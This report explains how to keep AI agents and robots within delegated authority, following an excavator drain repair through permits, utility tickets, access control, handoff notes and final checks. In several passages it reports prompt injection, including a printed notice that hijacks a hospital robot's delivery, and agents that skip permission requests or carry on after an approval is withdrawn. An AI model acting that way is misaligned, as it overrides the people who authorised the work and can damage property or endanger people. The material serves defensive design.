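Software updates are a more ordinary problem. X-17 keeps the same chip, key and serial number after an update, but may dig faster or stop later when a person approaches. Kumar Sokka, whose company sells access-control systems, says in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Humanoids are on the factory floor. But who controls access?* that "a changed robot is effectively a different worker on your floor". He wants a robot's identity to include its software version and task, and wants sites to recheck its permissions when either changes. HDP-P, a version of the Human Delegation Provenance protocol for physical machines, has fields for hardware and software.

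Attestation can show that the software has changed, but not whether the new version is acceptable. The software's maker will normally add the update to its list of approved hashes, and a verifier that uses this list will accept it, even though the park operator may have agreed to the old version after watching it work. One solution is to record the exact version in the approval and postpone updates until the job is over. Urgent safety fixes would be an exception, and someone would repeat the relevant tests after installing them.

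That doesn't cover software outside the machine. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), in *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）*, a law firm's guide for robotics companies, point out that the hardware, AI model, cloud service and installation often come from different firms, and that a model update can undo the effect of earlier checks. If X-17 sends camera images to a model in a data centre, measurements of its start-up can stay the same while the model that recognises people changes. The guide recommends finding out who can update or stop the system remotely. The excavator firm should know this before it promises anyone an approved version.

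### Who may track a robot

A public identifier also makes it easier to track the people around a machine. Remote ID gives the position of the control station, so a stranger who dislikes a drone can find its pilot. Someone who logged X-17's number across a city could work out who the excavator firm's customers are, and a robot in a private home could reveal when its owner is away. Besides ID numbers, the Chinese platform logs joint wear, battery status and AI training data, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*.

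Supporters of public identifiers can reply that people need a way to find out who owns a machine that has injured them or entered their garden, and that a private certificate readable only by business partners doesn't help them. The designers of Remote ID tried to serve both interests by letting operators of drones with built-in equipment broadcast a session ID instead of the serial number, so that bystanders can report a drone without being able to recognise it on every flight. The pilot's position is still visible, so this answers only part of the objection.

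An excavator can reveal less than a drone, because people can walk up to it and read a sign. X-17 could display a number valid only for Thursday's job and a telephone number that the excavator firm answers. The firm would keep the record linking the job number to the machine's serial number, and disclose it after an accident or to an authority entitled to ask. The attendant and the park operator would still receive the full certificate, because they decide whether the machine may start. A tenant of Building B who wants to know why the excavator is there needs only the telephone number.

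## Getting permission to enter and work on the site

X-17 may be the approved excavator, and the letting company may want the trench, but no grant in the company's delegation chain can contain a right to dig in the park operator's ground. That permission has to come from outside the chain, sometimes from several parties at once. If M is the set of actions that the current mandate allows, and L₁ to Lₖ are the sets that the k site controllers allow, an action a may go ahead only if

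a ∈ M ∩ L₁ ∩ … ∩ Lₖ

Raising the budget to €5,000 enlarges M and changes none of the other sets.

Building sites, utilities and aviation authorities already have procedures for giving such permission. Daily use has tested them more than the draft protocols for delegation, but most of these procedures are designed for a human crew.

### Who can say yes

| Party | What it can usually permit | Example at Building B |
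|---|---|---|
| Owner or operator of the land | Entry, digging and parking machines | The park operator, for the ground outside the building |
| Tenant | Entry to the rooms it rents | A firm whose basement contains an inspection hatch |
| Main contractor | Entry to the part of a site where it is building | A builder who has fenced off half the car park |
| Utility | Work on its own pipes and cables | The water company, if the broken pipe turns out to be a public sewer |
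| Airspace authority | Flights | The aviation regulator, if the contractor wants photographs from a drone |

A land register lists the owner, but the owner may have given someone else control of the land. The plan attached to a lease is often more useful because it shows where the letting company's area ends. A lease can also include a standing right to repair the drains that serve a building. The agent might then only have to give notice, but that right also came from the landowner, and any conditions on hours or methods still apply.

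If the documents are unclear, the agent should ask the park operator in writing who decides on excavations, and then get that person's answer. A receptionist's reply of "That should be fine" is probably not permission to dig a trench.

### Induction, permit to work and gate code

Work on many sites starts with an induction, a briefing on the site's rules, hazards, escape routes and emergency contacts. The excavator's attendant and anyone who operates it remotely can attend. Someone also has to turn the rules into machine settings, such as a speed limit or a forbidden zone around the bicycle shed. An attendant hired through RentAHuman on Wednesday will probably have no induction on record, so the excavator firm should arrange one before 08:00.

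For riskier jobs, the site may also require a permit to work. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes this as a formal system that states exactly what work people will do, when, and which parts are safe. Its examples include welding and cutting into pipes that carry hazardous substances. It doesn't mention trenches, though HSE's *Permit to Work Systems*, written for chemical plants, includes excavation among the types of work a permit may describe. A business park might manage with a simpler written consent, but the same steps would help:

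1. Request: the contractor describes the work, the exact place, the method, the machine and the hours.
2. Hazard check: a responsible person assesses the job, inspects the ground and looks for conflicts with other work nearby.
3. Issue: the site's authorised person signs the permit, and the people doing the job sign to show that they understand the risks and precautions.
4. Handover: if the job outlasts a shift, the crew leaves it in a safe state, with clear instructions for the next crew.
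5. Suspension: the site can pause the permit, for example during an alarm, and checks the conditions again before work resumes.
6. Close-out: the crew hands the area back, and the site cancels the permit once the area is safe.

Healthy Working Lives' *Permit to work*, a Scottish guide, includes separate signatures for acceptance, extension, hand-back and cancellation. An extension needs its own signature because whoever checked the hazards may have assumed daylight or an empty car park.

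An agent can write a permit request in seconds, but a good permit system limits what software can do after that. HSE's main guide, *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (HSG250), says that nobody should be able to issue an electronic permit remotely without a site visit. This would rule out a permit that one program requests and another grants. The guide also says that nobody should be able to alter an issued permit without informing everyone affected, and that the system must be able to print copies for display at the job. Following the guide is not compulsory, but a company that does so will normally be doing enough to comply with British law.

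When the work changes, the permit has to change too. SafeContractor, a firm that accredits contractors, says in its *Guidance Note 12* that only a permit's authorised originator may amend or cancel it. In the drain repair, that person works for the park operator, so the manager and the agent can only ask for an amendment.

HSE says a major accident could result from failures such as wrong information about the work, disregard for a permit's terms and unauthorised staff. In one case it describes, an employee deliberately ignored the permit system to help an operator. Nobody assessed a breathing line, and the operator inhaled nitrogen instead of air. The office assistant that skipped an access request because of a deadline was also, in a sense, trying to help. Agents built to be helpful may be especially prone to bypassing permission for this reason.

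Once the permit is in order, the park can issue a gate code that works on Thursday from 07:45 to 16:15. If the gate software takes these times from the permit, suspending the permit can also block the code. This keeps people out after the permit ends but does not control what they do inside. HSE stresses that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe, and issuing a gate code does even less to make it safe.

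### The US 811 ticket

Anyone who plans to dig in the United States should first contact 811, a free service that helps people avoid buried pipes and cables. *More Than 60 Million Americans Plan to Dig This Spring*, from Common Ground Alliance, an association that works to prevent damage to buried lines, explains the process. A local centre takes the request and passes it to the utilities in the area. Locators then mark the approximate position of the utilities' lines with flags or paint. The record of the request, called a ticket, describes the place and the planned work.

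Filing a ticket notifies the utilities, but the landowner still has to consent. Locators generally mark only the lines that utilities own. In a business park, the cables to the car-park lamps and the entrance barrier may belong to the park, so someone has to ask the park's operator about them separately.

Tickets expire because paint washes away and utilities lay new lines. Their duration depends on the state, so an agent should look up the local rule for every job. OUPS's *Ticket Life Committee Minutes 06052025* (2026), from Ohio's call centre, record that members had settled on 16 calendar days as a compromise, in place of 10 working days, partly because calendar days are easier to track. One member mentioned 45, 30 and 21 days as options that would match other states. The minutes don't establish what Ohio law now requires.

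*Leading Damage Root Causes and Corresponding Best Practices*, a 2019 industry report, recommends that the excavator ask the centre to refresh the ticket if digging continues. One member of the Ohio committee said that excavators there can update even an expired ticket, because the wording stays the same. A trench on the west side would need different wording, so it would require a new request.

A safety talk from Call Before You Dig, Connecticut's call centre, describes almost the same mistake. A contractor with an active ticket dug outside the marked area to install a fire hydrant. The crew found sand and warning tape, which often lie above a buried line, and should have stopped to check whether their ticket covered that spot. According to the talk, the contractor should have requested a new ticket for the hydrant and waited for its start date.

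Who makes the request also matters. Pennsylvania PUC (2025), the state's utility regulator, summarises a case in which nobody had obtained a ticket. The regulator withdrew the alleged violations against the general contractor because the contractor had hired another firm to dig. This case doesn't settle the rule in other states, but the letting company's agent should at least ask for a ticket number and check that the ticket covers the excavator firm's work.

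Digging may not be able to start on Thursday even if the 811 request was made on Monday. Heavy Equipment Guide reports that, in an analysis of eight 811 centres, excavators had an average 38% chance of being unable to start on time because utilities had not fully responded. Many centres now pass on each utility's response electronically, so an agent can check whether every utility has responded, and it should not take a missing response as evidence that there are no lines.

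### What causes the damage

Common Ground Alliance's *DIRT Data Summary & Trends* (2026) analyses 221,717 unique reports of damage to buried lines in 2025. Telecom and cable television accounted for 51% of the damaged facilities and natural gas for 36%. Water and sewer work, which includes jobs like the drain repair, caused 27% of the damage to gas lines, more than any other type of work.

Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *Underground Utility Damage Worsened in 2025* (2026) gives the ten most common causes, grouped here by what went wrong:

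| What went wrong | Share of damage in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nobody notified 811 | 22.3% |
| Marks were missing or wrong because of a locator's error or a lack of response | 27.6% |
| The excavator dug too close to a verified line, failed to expose the line first, or used another poor practice | 30.9% |
| The excavator dug outside the area on the ticket | 3.0% |
| The excavator dug after the ticket expired | 2.2% |
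| Causes outside the top ten | 14.0% |

The two causes most like the mistake in the drain repair, a wrong area and an expired ticket, add up to only 5.2%, but that doesn't mean they are harmless. The data leave out trenches dug in the wrong place that hit nothing. They also can't show how risky it is to dig on an expired ticket, because nobody knows how often people do so without an accident.

An agent could do more to reduce the 22.3% by refusing to release any digging order without a ticket number. This check would not reduce the 27.6%, because the marks can be wrong even when the ticket is valid. The crew still has to expose the line carefully, so the drain mandate allows only hand tools within half a metre of a marked cable or pipe.

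The Alliance also publishes an index of damage, which starts at 100 for 2022, fell to 94 in 2023 and reached a record 102 in 2025. According to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *As Underground Utility Damage Index Reaches Record High* (2026), the index comes from a model and reporting is voluntary, so it isn't a count of all accidents. Water Online's *New Report* (2026) gives the Alliance's estimate that the damage costs the US economy $83.2 billion a year, including disruption to businesses and communities.

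An agent should request marks only where it has a real plan to dig. Requesting them on every side of Building B on Monday, in case the manager changes the plan, might spare one customer a delay but would burden everyone else. Construction Equipment Guide (2026) reports that an association of locating contractors counts excessive tickets among the system's problems and says that 811 was designed for fewer than a million requests a year. HSE mentions a similar overload of work permits at the start of a shift. Software that can file requests with almost no effort could worsen both problems.

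### Automated permission for drones

If the contractor wanted to photograph the trench with a drone flying below 400 feet in controlled airspace around an American airport, the pilot would also need authorization from the FAA. The Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) automates many of these requests through apps from FAA-approved companies.

The pilot enters the area, altitude and time, and LAANC compares them with an FAA map of pre-approved altitudes. If the map allows 200 feet over the business park, LAANC automatically approves a request for 150 feet in near real time. If a commercial pilot asks for 300 feet, the request goes to the air traffic facility, which can approve or deny it, according to an older FAA notice, *N JO 7210.909 LAANC*. Pilots can apply up to 90 days ahead, according to FAA's *Part 107 Airspace Authorizations*.

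That approval can become outdated in the meantime. FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs* says that LAANC works at the planning stage, and FAA's *UAS Data Exchange (LAANC)* says that it provides airspace authorization only. Pilots must still check the weather, all airspace restrictions and official notices about temporary hazards. They also need the park operator's consent to take off from its car park. Remote ID, the broadcast that identifies a drone in flight, does not provide any of these permissions.

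LAANC can process requests so quickly because one authority controls the airspace and has decided in advance which flights it will accept. A business park could do the same by publishing a map of places where it accepts shallow trenches and having a person decide on all other requests. But the map would have to show buried lines accurately, and the damage figures suggest that even professional locators often get them wrong.

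LAANC handles requests under Part 107, the US rule for small commercial drones, and under a separate law for recreational flyers. Part 107 normally requires the crew to keep the drone in sight, so LAANC approval is not enough for a drone that an agent sends out with no pilot nearby. The proposed Part 108 would set rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that Part 108 would impose stricter requirements on riskier flights, and that a companion rule, Part 146, would let the FAA oversee automated data services for drones.

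The FAA had a legal deadline of 7 December 2026 to issue the final Part 108 rule. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that the rule had been under federal review since 10 July. Until the rule is in force, an agent should plan to use a pilot who can see the drone or to get a specific exemption from the FAA.

### Robots at doors and lifts

Suppose the contractor first wants a small wheeled robot to inspect the drain from the basement of Building B. The robot has to take a lift and pass through a locked door, but it has no hand to press a button or hold a badge.

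Open-RMF, an open-source system for coordinating robots with buildings, uses messages to request access to doors and lifts. A door request contains the requester's name, the door's name and the desired position, open or closed. If two robots need the same door, the software keeps it open until both have released it. A lift request contains the lift's name, the destination floor and a session number. The lift serves the requesting robot until the robot's software ends the session.

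Singapore published a technical reference, TR 93, in 2021 for exchanging data between robots, lifts and automated doorways. Connecting four makes of robot to three makes of lift separately would require 12 pieces of software, one for each pairing. A shared format reduces that to seven, one for each make.

Such messages can open a door but don't determine who should be allowed through it. Open-RMF's basic door and lift requests have no field for a work order or for the consent of the tenant who rents the basement. A building operator who wants to check these has to do so before the request reaches the door.

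ProptechOS, which sells building-management software, describes one way to add this check in its *Agentic Proptech Webinar Series* (2026). The company says its own software agents start with no access. Before each task, an agent describes exactly what it intends to do and cites the task or work order that authorises it. It then receives temporary access, which the system withdraws afterwards. The company compares this to a paper work order that lets a contractor into a building for one job. It also warns that outside consultants often keep access to building systems long after their project has ended.

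The same approach could give the inspection robot access to the lift and one basement door for an hour. But the work order has to be current, because if it still lists "east side", the system will follow it and grant access for the wrong job. Something other than the agent should also compare the agent's description of the task with the order, because an agent that has misunderstood the task will describe it wrongly.

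Sokka, the access-control executive, recommends much the same for humanoids in car plants. He told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that a robot sent to fetch a part should be able to enter only the zone where the part is, and if possible only for that job or shift. He wants sites to be able to withdraw its access within seconds. He argues that most access systems can't do this alone, because their designers expected permissions to change over days, as people join, move or leave.

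Both companies sell products that fit their advice, and neither presents measurements of how well it works. The advice is still sensible, because narrow and temporary access limits the harm from any mistake, whether a person, an agent or a robot makes it. But ProptechOS's account covers software agents, so it is not evidence that the method works for machines passing through real doors.

### Moving the trench to the west side

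When the manager moves the trench on Wednesday at 17:00, the park operator's permission for the east side no longer covers the work the letting company wants.

The agent therefore has to go back through the list:

| Item | Does it cover the west side? | What the agent has to request |
|---|---|---|
| Site permission | No | Consent to the new area, with a map, the dimensions, the machine and the hours |
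| Hazard check and any permit to work | No, because the inspector looked at the east side | A new inspection and an amended or new permit |
| Marks for buried lines | No | New marks, through whoever is responsible for the ticket, and the park's plans of its own cables |
| Approval of X-17 | Perhaps not | Confirmation that the ground there can carry 5.2 tonnes |
| Induction | Yes, if it covered the whole park | An update on the new work area and escape route |
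| Gate code | It may still open the gate | A code that matches the new permission |

In the United States, waiting for the marks would probably be enough to rule out digging on Thursday, because the Alliance advises people to contact 811 a few days beforehand. The agent should find this out before the manager confirms the change. It could then reply at 17:05 that the trench can't be dug on Thursday if it is moved, and the manager may decide that the east side is good enough.

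If the manager still wants the west side, the agent should ask the park operator to replace the old permission instead of adding a second one. With both in force, the park's records would show permission for a trench on either side, and an excavator that followed Monday's order would pass the site check.

On Thursday morning, the gate may be open anyway, because the old code still works or a delivery van has just driven through. The park operator can let a vehicle in without agreeing to an excavation, so X-17's software should accept only the operator's permission for this trench as consent to dig, not a signal from the gate.

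## Keeping the instructions unchanged on the way to the machine

Even when every permission for the drain repair is in order, X-17 can dig the wrong trench because someone accidentally changed the instructions. The manager's words pass through the agent, the contractor's office, the excavator firm's planning software and a work sheet before X-17 digs. A chain check compares structured fields, so it would reject a grant for a longer trench. But much of the detail is outside the grants, in e-mails, summaries and plans. Often nobody signs these, and if the last person to rewrite them does, the signature is valid even if the rewrite is inaccurate.

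### Five ways to spoil an order

| What goes wrong | In the drain repair | What happens on site |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase drops a condition | "Hand tools only within 0.5 m of a marked cable" becomes "take care near cables" | The excavator digs right beside a cable |
| A unit or coordinate frame changes | The 0.5 m becomes 0.5 feet, or about 15 cm | The bucket comes 35 cm closer to the cable than the manager allowed |
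| Someone mistakes the address | On the phone, "Building B" sounds like "Building D" | The trench is behind the wrong building |
| Someone merges two versions | A summary combines "west side" from Wednesday with "cables marked" from an earlier e-mail about the east side | The excavator digs where nobody has marked the cables |
| Software takes text it meets for an order | The planner reads an old notice on a fence that directs diggers to the west side | The plan changes, though the manager has changed nothing |

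A wrong coordinate frame is harder to notice than a wrong unit, because every number stays the same. Suppose the planner measures the mandate's "north" along a wall that is turned by an angle θ from north on the map. A point at distance r from the survey mark then moves by

d = 2r sin(θ/2)

With r = 12 m and θ = 10°, the trench ends up about 2.1 m from where it should be.

When a summary merges different versions of the instructions, each phrase can be traced to a genuine e-mail, but nobody approved the combination.

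The old notice on the fence is an accident, but people can also plant text on purpose so that a language model will follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection. It works because a model receives its owner's order and everything else it reads as one stream of input, and can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. The tenant who asked the contractor to open the drain behind Building D probably meant no harm, but software that follows such a message would also follow a malicious one.

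### The wrong house in Texas

Mistaken addresses are a much older problem than AI agents. In March 2016, a demolition crew in Rowlett, Texas, tore down a duplex at 7601 Cousteau Drive that its owners had hoped to repair after a tornado. The crew's order was for 7601 Calypso Drive, a block away. News reports at the time traced the mistake to Google Maps, which showed the Calypso address at the house on Cousteau Drive.

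The crew had a genuine order, and the house seemed to match it because it had the right number and storm damage. They could have noticed the mistake by reading the street sign. X-17's attendant could be misled in the same way by a drain cover behind Building D that looks just like the one behind Building B.

### What agents lose when they pass work on

Measurements of how AI agents alter each other's instructions are recent and come from invented office tasks, games and puzzles, so applying them to a building site is an extrapolation.

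Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied conditions that should stop an action. In each test, a model reviewed a request and correctly found that something was missing, such as approval to share a document outside the company. A model then wrote a handoff note, and an executor that saw the note but not the full policy chose the action. When the note stated the condition directly, no executor took a forbidden action. After several simulated rounds of summarising, 97.2% of the notes no longer presented the condition as binding, and executors took a forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality.

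Notes that left the matter to the next agent were more dangerous. The condition stopped being binding in fewer of them (76.7%), but 60.8% of the executors took a forbidden action. In the drain repair, "check with the park about cables if needed" would be such a note, because it lets the contractor decide whether to make a check the manager required.

These rates are probably higher than they would be with more cautious executors, because the researchers told the executors to treat the note as authoritative and to let caveats pass. The comparison between notes is more informative than the absolute figures.

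Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, found that a strong model lost almost nothing in a different task. A model received a brief with twelve facts and passed it on, six times in a row. The strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five formats, while a small 1.5-billion-parameter model preserved between 61% and 82%, depending on the format. Zeng told every model to pass on the complete brief, whereas many of the notes about missing approvals had to be short or fit into an existing plan. Capable models thus seem to copy instructions well and to lose conditions mainly when they condense or reinterpret them.

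Two other results fit this explanation. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that remembers eight rounds in an unfamiliar world with a chain of eight agents, each leaving the next a 300-character note. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history did not pass through the notes. Using a stronger model did not remove the loss. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), which simulates work in 52 professional fields, reports that even leading models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over long workflows.

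Locations seem especially vulnerable. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of copies of the same model on puzzles that one copy could usually solve alone, giving each copy half the information. All 11 models' scores fell most on spatial puzzles, where the partners have to agree on a reference frame. The scoring program tried all sixteen combinations of origin, orientation and axis order, so pairs did not lose points for choosing an unusual one. Pairs that failed were more likely to state facts that neither partner had been given, and less likely to ask each other questions or recalculate the answer.

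### The hospital robot and the notice

Unlike a handoff note, text that a robot reads on its way can come from someone outside the chain. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a defence and explains it with the example of a hospital robot. An authorised operator tells the robot to carry a package of medicine from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. The robot may use the public corridor and its obstacle sensors, but may not enter private offices, record video or deliver to another station. On the way, its camera reads a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103.

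The notice may be genuine, malicious or out of date. The robot's planner, a language model, takes it for an update and plans a safe route to Station 103. A safety monitor would approve every movement, because the robot hits nobody and keeps to the speed limit. But the operator never authorised a delivery to Station 103. Chepuri and Srivastava call this "safety-compliant mission hijacking", and AuthGuard-R prevents it as follows:

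1. Before the robot leaves, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission. This names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the numerical limits, any conditions on the robot's state, the expiry time and the version. If an important field is unclear, the software has to ask. The operator confirms the result and signs it.
2. The planner reads the mission and whatever the robot observes, and proposes an action, in this case a delivery to Station 103.
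3. Other software converts the proposal into a fixed format and gives each value a source label. The label for "Station 103" is "camera".
4. The authorization gate, a program without a language model, checks the signature, the expiry time, the robot's identity, whether the mission is still active, and every field of the proposed action. It rejects the delivery because the signed destination is Station 101 and a camera may not change it.
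5. A separate safety gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot moves only if both gates accept.

In symbols, let Π(s, t) be the set of actions that the signed mission allows when the robot is in state s at time t, and let S(s) be the set of actions that are safe in that state. The robot may carry out an action a only if

a ∈ Π(s, t) and a ∈ S(s)

A source label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. The mission's policy then determines what each source may do:

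| Source | What it may do |
|---|---|
| Operator with a verified identity | Create or change ordinary mission fields |
| Authorised supervisor | Approve exceptional or risky actions |
| Trusted sensors | Update facts such as the robot's position |
| Camera text, speech and retrieved documents | Inform the planner, but change no mission field |
| Language model | Propose actions, but grant no authority |

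The gate would reject Station 103 even without a label, because it isn't the signed destination. The labels keep the notice from changing the mission that the gate checks against. They also let the gate report that camera text caused the attempted change, which helps whoever has to decide what to do next.

For X-17, the signed mission would contain the rectangle on the east side, the dimensions and the rule about hand tools. If the planner read the old notice on the fence and proposed a trench on the west side, the gate would reject it because it didn't match the mission. The safety gate might have accepted that trench, since the ground there may be firm.

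### 109 of 240

Chepuri and Srivastava tested two language models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, and manipulated their inputs in 120 trials each. Claude followed the injected change in 23 trials and Qwen in 86. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions.

The first figure is more informative than the second. The gate compares fields by fixed rules, so it should reject every proposal that conflicts with a correctly written mission, and the trials confirm that it does. The 109 show that a planner's own judgment is poor protection and varies greatly between models. A separate test used eleven invented actions designed to be safe but unauthorised. A safety gate alone let all eleven through, which illustrates why a safety check is not enough. The two gates together stopped all eleven and still accepted seven legitimate actions, but seven is too few to show how often the system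 would obstruct ordinary work.

The results are preliminary. The planners produced actions as data, and no robot or simulator carried them out, so the trials don't show how well the gate would work with moving machinery, drifting sensors or long jobs. The gate also depends on correct information. If the positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the gate may approve an action in the wrong room.

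An error in the mission is just as harmful. During the tests, one mission omitted the condition that the robot return to base only when its battery was low, so the gate accepted an unwanted return. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

### Mistakes made before the signature

In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a signature helps when several agents share an office task. One agent read the user's request and listed each requirement as an exact quotation with a condition that software could test. Ordinary code signed the list and later compared the final decision with it.

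When the researchers altered a requirement on the user's list in transit, a system using the model Qwen3-8B went ahead with a decision that broke the user's requirements in 79.2% of runs when the list was unsigned and in none when it was signed. With the signed list, the system detected the change and stopped, so it didn't complete the task either.

The signature gave little protection against manipulation that happened before signing. When the researchers manipulated the input of the agent that wrote the list, signed lists led to bad decisions in 37.5% to 97.2% of runs, depending on the model. In all these cases, the list was already wrong when the code signed it.

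Chen and colleagues then tested a set of automatic checks to run before signing, such as a check for obligations in the request that are missing from the list. The checks blocked all the bad decisions caused by manipulation, but they also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests. These results are a best case, because the researchers derived some of the rules from the same attacks. They also recommend that a person confirm requirements with irreversible effects before signing. In the drain repair, the manager could do this on a screen that shows each field of the mandate beside the sentence it came from. A field with no source sentence, such as a rule the agent proposed itself, would stand out.

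### If Station 101 really is closed

A rigid gate can block a correct change of plan. If the notice in the hospital is true, a robot that still goes to Station 101 leaves a nurse without medicine. A human porter would read the notice, walk to Station 103 and probably be right. Such surprises are common in physical work, and one reason to use a language model as a planner is that it can respond to them.

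Under AuthGuard-R, the robot can respond to the notice by stopping, asking the operator, or accepting a separately signed update, but the notice itself cannot authorise a change to the mission. If the operator finds that Station 101 is closed, they sign a new version of the mission with Station 103 as the destination, and the gate lets the delivery through.

This still takes time, and the operator may not answer. Someone could also keep a robot idle by repeatedly showing it false warnings. The operator can avoid some delays by signing alternatives in advance, such as "Station 101, or Station 103 if the ward confirms that 101 is closed". This makes sense for urgent medicine, where waiting is dangerous and the likely problems are easy to predict.

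Stopping is usually the better choice for the drain, because an idle excavator costs a few hundred euros, while a trench in the wrong place may cut a cable. The manager can still sign permission in advance for some changes, such as shifting the trench within the agreed rectangle.

### Read-back, paint and a second map

| Remedy | Works well against | Works poorly against |
|---|---|---|
| Structured fields | Dropped conditions, missing units, merged versions | A wrong address, which the field faithfully preserves |
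| The original beside each summary | Dropped conditions and changed wording | Receivers who read only the summary |
| Read-back by the receiver | Misheard addresses and misunderstood frames | A mistake that the sender has made too |
| Markings on site | The wrong building or side | Missing conditions, and marks that are old or false |
| Independent confirmation of location | A wrong address or frame | Dropped conditions, and a second source with the same error |

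Structured fields make it harder to lose information, because an empty field is more noticeable than a missing sentence. When Sun and colleagues tested missing approvals, summaries with a fixed structure weakened the condition in 27.8% of cases instead of 97.2%, and none led to a forbidden action. But fields don't correct wrong entries. Zeng inserted a wrong name into messages between small models, and it survived three further handoffs in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format. With two of the three main models that Chen and colleagues tested, signed lists did slightly worse than ordinary structured messages when nobody interfered, because the software enforced requirements that the agent had extracted wrongly.

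Keeping the original beside the summary lets the receiver compare the two and restore what was lost. Sun and colleagues took 64 weakened notes and restored four details: that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do in the meantime. The share of executors that took a forbidden action fell from 85.2% to zero. A reminder to check authorization reduced it to 1.6% but left the notes unrepaired, so the next reader would receive the same weakened notes. On site, the attendant's tablet should therefore show the signed mandate beside the work sheet. A strong model can also help by copying instead of paraphrasing. When Zeng told one to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes verbatim, all twelve facts survived all six handoffs.

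In a read-back, the receiver restates the details of the instruction, as in the contractor's reply to a phone order, and the sender compares them with what they meant. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic control. A read-back is more useful when the receiver describes their own plan instead of repeating the sender's numbers. If X-17's planner had the wrong direction for north, it could still repeat "12 m east, 3 m north" correctly. If it instead drew the planned trench on a photo of Building B, the manager could see that the trench was in the wrong place.

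The read-back should also reach someone who knows the original instruction. If the agent misunderstood the manager, the contractor can read the order back to the agent accurately without either of them noticing the mistake. For a dangerous job, the attendant's read-back should go to the manager, or at least to someone who has the signed mandate open.

Receivers also need to be willing to question an order. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation for a difference in rank or experience so large that it hinders communication. They warn that AI agents may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request, because their training encourages them to please and to follow instructions. Requiring agents to ask about certain fields every time would avoid relying on their willingness to object. *AgentAsk* (2025) recommends asking a targeted question at the handoff when a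 value looks doubtful, before later agents build on it. In the drain example, the contractor's software could always ask for the unit when a number is given without one.

Markings let people on site check the order without a computer. The contractor could paint the outline of the trench on the ground with the mandate's version number beside it, and hang a tag on the drain cover. But paint can be out of date, and a stranger can move a tag, so a marking should have no more authority than the notice in the hospital. If a marking doesn't match the order, the attendant should stop and ask, and never treat the marking as a reason to dig somewhere else.

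A location check is independent only if it does not rely on the source of the original mistake. The crew in Rowlett would have learned nothing by opening the same map on a second phone. An ordinary satellite receiver, typically accurate to a few metres, may be enough to distinguish Building B from Building D, but not to place a trench beside a cable. X-17 needs a more precise receiver or a measurement from the survey mark to do that. The attendant can also ask someone from the park to point out the drain before the engine starts, without first telling them where the work sheet puts it.

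## Checking authority again when the work starts and while it runs

By the time the attendant knows where the drain is and X-17 could start digging, most of the checks were done earlier, some of them days before, and any of the permissions may have changed since. Someone has to repeat the checks just before the bucket touches the ground and continue some of them while X-17 digs. The evidence on how to do this comes from simulations, software controllers and digital services, so applying it to a real excavator is an extrapolation.

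### The gap between checking and digging

Suppose the attendant's tablet confirms at 07:50 that the mandate is current, the manager changes the trench's planned location at 07:55, and X-17 starts digging at 08:00. The tablet's answer was correct at 07:50 but out of date by the time digging started. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in a factory. A planner built on a language model takes about a second to produce a command to restart a conveyor, and the command may then wait for someone to confirm it. In the meantime, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed when it reaches the controller, but it could now start the conveyor while someone has their hands in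 it.

Similar failures have already occurred in software products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about flaws, all since fixed, in three AI agent products. In 12, the agent did something its approval didn't cover. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewritten script.

The usual remedy is to check authority again at the last possible moment. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends doing this immediately before any consequential step, such as sending a part for fabrication. The check covers whether the approval still stands, whether anyone has already used it, and whether it applies to this exact action. It should be atomic, meaning nothing can change between one part of the check and the next.

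### One condition with five parts

For the drain repair, the last check combines everything that the parties established separately. X-17 may start an action a at time t only if

go(a, t) = m(t) ∧ l(t) ∧ r(t) ∧ w(a, t) ∧ s(t)

is true. The symbol ∧ means "and". All five parts have to be true at the same moment, so an answer from 07:30 and another from 07:50 are not enough. Here are the answers on Thursday at 08:00, when X-17 is about to dig on the east side:

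| Part | Who can answer | Answer at 08:00 |
|---|---|---|
| m: the mandate is current | The letting company's server | No, because the manager replaced version 1 on Wednesday |
| l: the site permission is current | The park operator | Yes |
| r: the machine is the approved one | X-17's chip, checked against the last grant | Yes |
| w: the action is within scope | A program that compares the planned trench with the current mandate and permission | No, because the mandate now specifies the west side |
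| s: the physical state is as expected | Sensors and the attendant | Yes, if nobody has parked over the drain |

A gateway program that every hydraulic command must pass through should check the condition. On an excavator without a gateway, the attendant can do this with a checklist and two phone calls, and keep the key until every answer is yes.

The AI agent is a poor choice for rechecking whether work is still authorized. Santos-Grueiro gave five language models tasks in which someone withdrew or changed an approval halfway through. The prompt stated the authorization rule. When the models received no notice of the change, all five mostly completed the task anyway, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. Timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. A gateway that always checks the current status does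 not rely on the model to look for changes.

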